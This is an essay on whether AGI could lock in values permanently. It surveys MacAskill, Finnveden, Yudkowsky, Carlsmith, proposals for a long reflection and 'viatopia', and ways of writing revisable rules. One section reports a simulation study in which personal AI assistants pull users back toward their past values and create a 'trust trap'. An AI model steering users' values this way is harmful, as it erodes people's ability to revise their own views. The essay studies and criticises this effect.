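In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that what people do now could matter in the very long run, even though history has always been in flux. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison shows only that flux can end, so he also gives a reason to think that it will. He argues that values have kept changing because people die, can't fix the values of the next generation, and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, might remove all of these limits.

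A dominant country could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it, put that AI in charge of the police and the army, and store copies in many places. If experience seemed to be changing a working copy's judgment, officials could reload the original and compare the two. MacAskill likens this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution. Finnveden and colleagues add that copies could vote. If each has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case, a majority vote of three copies will be wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, and a majority vote of five 0.9 per cent. This works only if the errors are independent, not if the copies all misread the same clause. As a last resort, the institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, which would halt philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that a society could stay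 stable for a trillion years if aliens don't intervene. They argue that this is feasible but say little about whether anyone would do it.

Very long lives would have a similar effect. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. After AGI, most new minds would probably be artificial, and somebody would choose what they wanted. A dictator might then need neither copies of himself nor secret police, because his subjects could be built to adore him. A free society might also build its current moral opinions into its successors, and lose the fresh start that each generation of children now provides.

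People could edit themselves too. A zealot might make himself so certain of his religion that no evidence could change his mind, or make himself want to obey a particular teacher and want to keep that desire. Unlike the pill Gandhi refuses in the thought experiment, which would change his values, the zealot's edit would make any later change impossible.

Nobody needs all of this on the first day. Suppose the leaders of a world government can secure ten years in power, use them to secure twenty more, and use those to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly their risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in the first stage and halves at each later one, their chance of ruling for ever is

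0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

If the risk stays at 10 per cent a stage, they are sure to lose power eventually, but they have a 12 per cent chance of keeping it for twenty stages, or about ten million years.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. If the future had even odds of being wonderful or worthless, a fall of a third would be like learning enough to shift the odds to about 79 to 21, in either direction. On his estimate, a good deal would still be open in 2100. The estimate is a judgment and doesn't come from a model. It depends on AGI arriving and on somebody wanting to use it in this way.

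For the second point he relies on history, including the crusade in which Pope Innocent III had about 200,000 Cathars killed. This history shows that rulers were eager to crush their rivals, but not that they were eager to bind themselves. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution they could not later change. However, a ruler who lived forever and never changed his mind would lock in his values without binding himself to anything.

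### Whether losing one value would ruin the future

If some values are going to last, people have a reason to get them right first. In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky (2009) argues that a future missing just one component of human value would be worth almost nothing. He imagines three minds that each lack one. The first has almost every human value except the dislike of boredom, so it finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. The second wants the feelings that people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. The third makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them.

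One way to picture this is to multiply the components of value instead of adding them. If a future scores 1 for variety, 1 for contact with reality and 0 for conscious experience, on a scale from 0 to 1, its average is two thirds but its product is zero. Yudkowsky claims that more than one component works like this, but he doesn't claim that all of them do. He also denies that a clever enough AI would notice and restore what was missing, because it would judge any repair by the values it already had.

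Yudkowsky wants the future to inherit human "morals and metamorals", the second being the standards people use to revise the first. He would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he could not begin to understand. But changing for the better requires a criterion of improvement, and he thinks ours exists only in human brains. So his argument supports protecting people's ability to revise their values at least as much as it supports protecting any fixed list of them.

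That ability could also disappear gradually. Value drift is an unsteered change in values that the earlier holders would not endorse. *Beyond Existential Risk*, a Forethought paper, mentions a future in which evolutionary pressures wear away everything of value while civilisation carries on. The fear of drift gives everyone a motive to entrench their values, whatever those values are. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock anything in can look reckless, since a fascist regime might take over later. But a fascist would be equally worried about a later turn to liberal democracy.

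Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), asks why Yudkowsky's reasoning should apply only to machines. The best argument he can find for fragility is that two sets of values may agree about ordinary options but favour very different outcomes when somebody optimises very hard for one of them. The number of pages a student gets through is a fair measure of her revision until she tries to maximise it, because she can then score highest by turning pages without reading them. People's values could diverge from each other in the same way. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content to repeat a perfect experience for ever or to live inside a machine that supplied one, so by Yudkowsky's standard they would ruin the future if they controlled it.

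On these premises, a person could not trust even her own future self. If Mira reads a book, falls in love or has indigestion, her values may shift a little, and then no one would be fit to steer the universe. She would have to become dictator at once, before her values could change. Carlsmith doesn't hold this view, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He describes it to show what the premises imply unless something else limits them.

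One could stop them by assuming that people's values would converge on reflection, but nobody has shown that they would. Carlsmith also questions the assumption that one set of values has to win. People have never shared a utility function, and they live together partly because checks and balances keep any of them from gaining absolute power. He admits that having several rulers would not be enough, since the world could be divided between AIs that maximise staples and AIs that maximise thumb-tacks. People with decent values would still need enough power to protect those values. The fragility argument is therefore a better reason to keep any single optimiser from controlling the future than to put one's own values in control.

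### Waiting before deciding

Another way to avoid locking in a mistake is to postpone the decision. Ord and MacAskill have proposed a long reflection, a stable period in which humanity, already safe from catastrophe, would work out what is worth doing before doing anything irreversible. Suggested lengths in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* range from centuries to perhaps a million years. Even 10,000 years would be 0.001 per cent of a billion-year future.

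In passages of his book *What We Owe the Future* quoted in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, MacAskill hopes that different societies would try different ways of living, not just discuss them. He also hopes that people would move fairly freely between these societies, since migration is some evidence of which are better. Rules would stop any one culture from conquering the rest, and people would put off settling the stars.

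Those rules may be very demanding. In an excerpt posted as *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, the economist Robin Hanson observes that many small local choices add up within decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all irreversible change for centuries would take vastly more global coordination than preventing a few disasters such as nuclear war, and it would intrude much further into people's lives. Milder rules might forbid only a few large steps, such as claiming other star systems, but smaller changes would then keep closing off possibilities.

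*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* objects that a pause could also make people worse at thinking. In war and commerce, people suffer for misunderstanding the world. Without that pressure, ideas might spread because they are fun to believe or make their believers look good, and if the economy stopped growing, people might turn to moral propaganda to win a larger share of existing wealth. This objection assumes that a long reflection would restrict growth on Earth, which the essay admits is not certain. War also does little to correct ethical mistakes, since an army can understand artillery perfectly and still fight for slavery. The worry about propaganda is harder to dismiss. A reader's comment on the essay adds that people often form their moral identities in response to urgent problems, and a long reflection would begin only after people had dealt with most of those. Living through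 the reflection would itself shape the values that people were using it to discover.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether a thousand years of reflection might undo moral progress if that progress had come from luck. MacAskill replied that moral argument is a weak but real force, and that the purpose of waiting is to give it time to work.

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes a broader goal that includes the long reflection as one version. MacAskill defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on track for a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. He contrasts it with utopianism, which aims at a finished ideal that later generations usually find appalling, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which helps little when many huge problems arrive together. Just as lost hikers should climb to higher ground even before they know where to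 go, he thinks nearly any society would benefit from wealth, scientific knowledge, peace, trade and a very low risk of catastrophe. He also thinks society should keep many futures possible and arrange its debates so that better arguments win.

MacAskill compares viatopia to a good education, which keeps a teenager's options open. In Mira's case, both schools would leave her able to change career, but each would alter which careers she wanted. Viatopia may likewise keep many futures reachable, but it can't be neutral between them. A rich, scientific, trading civilisation might lose interest in ways of life that a poorer and more devout one would have treasured, even though nobody had forbidden them.

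It also doesn't have to arrive all at once. *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) suggests that the country leading in AI might pause development for a month and then decide whether to extend the pause. It might also invite representatives of every country to a month-long convention on how to govern a world with AGI, and they could adopt a constitution that lasted only a year. Each short period would give people time to judge whether they needed a longer one. A commenter objected that a gradual slide into lock-in could also happen this way, with a constitution renewed first for a month and then for a year. The two processes might look much the same from outside, but they differ in whether the people at each meeting are still free to refuse, which is also the difference between Daniel's weeks of listening to jazz and Elsa's time in the cult.

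### What has to be fixed, and who fixes it

Any plan to put off permanent decisions has to prevent anyone from forcing them early. At the least, it needs rules against seizing power, building weapons that could kill everyone, and staking permanent claims to space while others are still thinking. People also have to be able to speak freely and hear opposing views, or the delay won't lead to any real reflection. MacAskill's viatopia includes enough stability that no one can easily overturn these arrangements, so even it locks some things in, at least for a time.

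*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests ways to fix such rules without making them permanent. Treaties on space or on the rights of digital minds could lapse unless governments reauthorised them, and a ban on settling space could be explicitly temporary. The paper also shows how reducing the risk of extinction can make the future worse overall. Suppose a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to zero, but would make the future 5 per cent less valuable by reducing diversity and locking in more authoritarian control. If a free future is worth 100, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without the government and 95 with it. On these figures, people should refuse the government unless the risk it removes is above 5 per cent. In practice, nobody could measure the loss of diversity so exactly, and people who like order might not regard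 it as a loss.

It is also unclear who has the right to decide. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes MacAskill's advice that if lock-in will happen anyway, people should push for open-minded and "morally exploratory" values, and complains that he pays too little attention to individual conscience. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* accuses him and his movement of claiming to legislate for humanity without authority or consent. That seems unfair to someone who publishes arguments, as Mill did, and leaves others free to reject them. The accusation would be fairer against whoever called the convention. The country that leads in AI would choose the date and the deadline. Future people could not attend, and the digital minds whose rights were on the agenda might not exist yet.

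Rawls's method partly helps, because representatives who do not know whose values they speak for have a reason to protect everyone's freedom to revise their values. It works best for rules that nearly anybody could accept in that position, such as a ban on seizing power, and much less well for deciding how to use a galaxy.

### Assistants that hold people to their past

Lock-in might also happen without a dictator or a convention. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a study from Google DeepMind, modelled a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant that learns their values and, by talking to them, pulls them back towards what it has learned. In the model, a person's values (V), the assistant's record of them (M) and the values that would best suit current conditions (E) are all points in the same space. At each step,

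change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V) + s(N − V) + random variation

change in M = λ(V − M)

N is the average of the person's neighbours, and s is how strongly they influence her. The number w is how quickly people learn from their circumstances, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its record, and α is how strongly the assistant pulls. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they note that this is not the usual meaning of alignment. E drifts slowly and sometimes jumps.

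If E moves at a steady speed and we leave out the neighbours and the random variation, a person ends up trailing it by

(1/w) × (1 + α/λ) steps

At the study's standard setting of w = 0.05, someone with no assistant is 20 steps behind. With an assistant at the standard settings of α = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, she is 40 steps behind. Raising α to 0.4 increases the lag to 100 steps, but raising λ to 0.4 as well brings it back to 40. An assistant that pulls hard therefore causes much less lag if its record is up to date.

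The user may never notice the lag. The assistant always trails her by 1/λ steps, or 10 at the standard settings, however strongly it pulls on her. People in the model use an assistant more when it matches them more closely, so at these settings they would use it about 99.8 per cent of the time, even if they and the assistant had both fallen far behind events. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

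The main simulations followed 1,000 people and their assistants for 10,000 steps and described values along 60 dimensions. Stronger pulls left people worse adapted to a drifting environment and slower to recover from a sudden change. Recovery took longest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. In a smaller run with an extreme shock, people with α at 0.1 soon recovered, while those with α at 0.5 stayed badly adapted and kept relying on their assistants.

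The effect compounds when institutions follow public opinion. If k is how quickly they do so, conditions change at their outside speed divided by

1 + (k/w) × (1 + α/λ)

When k equals w, a society without assistants changes at half the outside speed. A society with assistants changes at a third of the outside speed when α equals λ, and at a sixth when α is four times λ.

Tomašev and colleagues also prove that, in the simplified case, any increase in α makes people worse off. This follows almost directly from their assumptions. The assistant has information about a person's past but none about the present that she lacks, so it can only slow her adaptation. The model also measures success by closeness to E, whatever E is. In a society sliding into persecution, someone whose assistant kept reminding her of her earlier decency would count as maladapted. Tomašev and colleagues say they make no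 ethical claims and that resisting social change can be a moral duty. Their model shows how an assistant could trap people in old values, but not whether those values were worse.

The same gap affects their remedy, an assistant that weakens its pull and updates its record faster when a person is far from E. This worked well in the simulations, but a real assistant would have to measure the distance between a person's values and the values that suited her circumstances. If it could do that, it could already tell which way she ought to change.

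### Three ways to write the rules

People who want to settle something for the long run can fix a specification of the good, fix a procedure for revising that specification, or adopt a procedure that can itself be revised. The table shows how each option would work when faced with three kinds of problems.

| | A question nobody foresaw | A faction manufactures voters | A majority wants to end revision for good |
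|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed specification | Officials apply the old list | The list stays the same | The list stays the same |
| Fixed procedure | People vote on it | The faction wins the vote | The rules forbid it |
| Revisable procedure | People vote, and can change how they vote | People change the rules in time, or the faction does | Revision ends |

A fixed specification is the hardest to capture, and it keeps every mistake its authors made. If an AI had enforced the old rule that landowners control the air above their land, it would have gone on treating aeroplanes as trespassers. Yudkowsky argues that leaving out one value can ruin everything, and nobody could add a missing value to a fixed list later. A central list may also reduce differences between communities. When Tomašev and colleagues added values chosen by developers to their model, distinct groups became more alike even if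 they had little contact.

Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to have an institution that resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. If the procedure for change is fixed, people can use it to correct bad decisions but not flaws in the procedure itself. Suppose a country of 100 million voters opposes a proposal by 60 million to 40 million. If supporters can create 21 million digital citizens who share their opinion, they will win by a million votes without breaking the founders' rules. To prevent this, the founders would have needed to decide in advance who counts as a citizen, but they adopted a procedure to avoid deciding that kind of question.

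People using a revisable procedure could close that loophole. MacAskill's renewable constitution works this way, and Yudkowsky wanted coherent extrapolated volition to be able to replace itself. The weakness is that however many reviews keep the procedure open, a later one could end revision permanently. If each yearly review had a 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that revision would still be possible after a hundred reviews would be only 37 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues argue more generally that a society with a constant chance of entering a permanent state will eventually enter one. It can avoid this only by making such states permanently very unlikely, which is already a kind of lock-in.

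Even the most open design needs at least one fixed rule, a ban on abolishing the ability to revise values, much as Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery. Somebody then has to interpret that rule. A ban on cancelling elections wouldn't stop a government from designing an electorate that always agreed with it. The rule would therefore have to cover how people form their values as well as how they vote, which raises the unsolved problem of telling growth from manipulation.

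A compromise would fix a few prohibitions of this kind and let every other rule expire unless people renewed it. Whether this is safe depends on what happens when a rule expires. If a temporary ban on settling space runs out while negotiators are deadlocked, the first country to launch may decide the question for everyone else.
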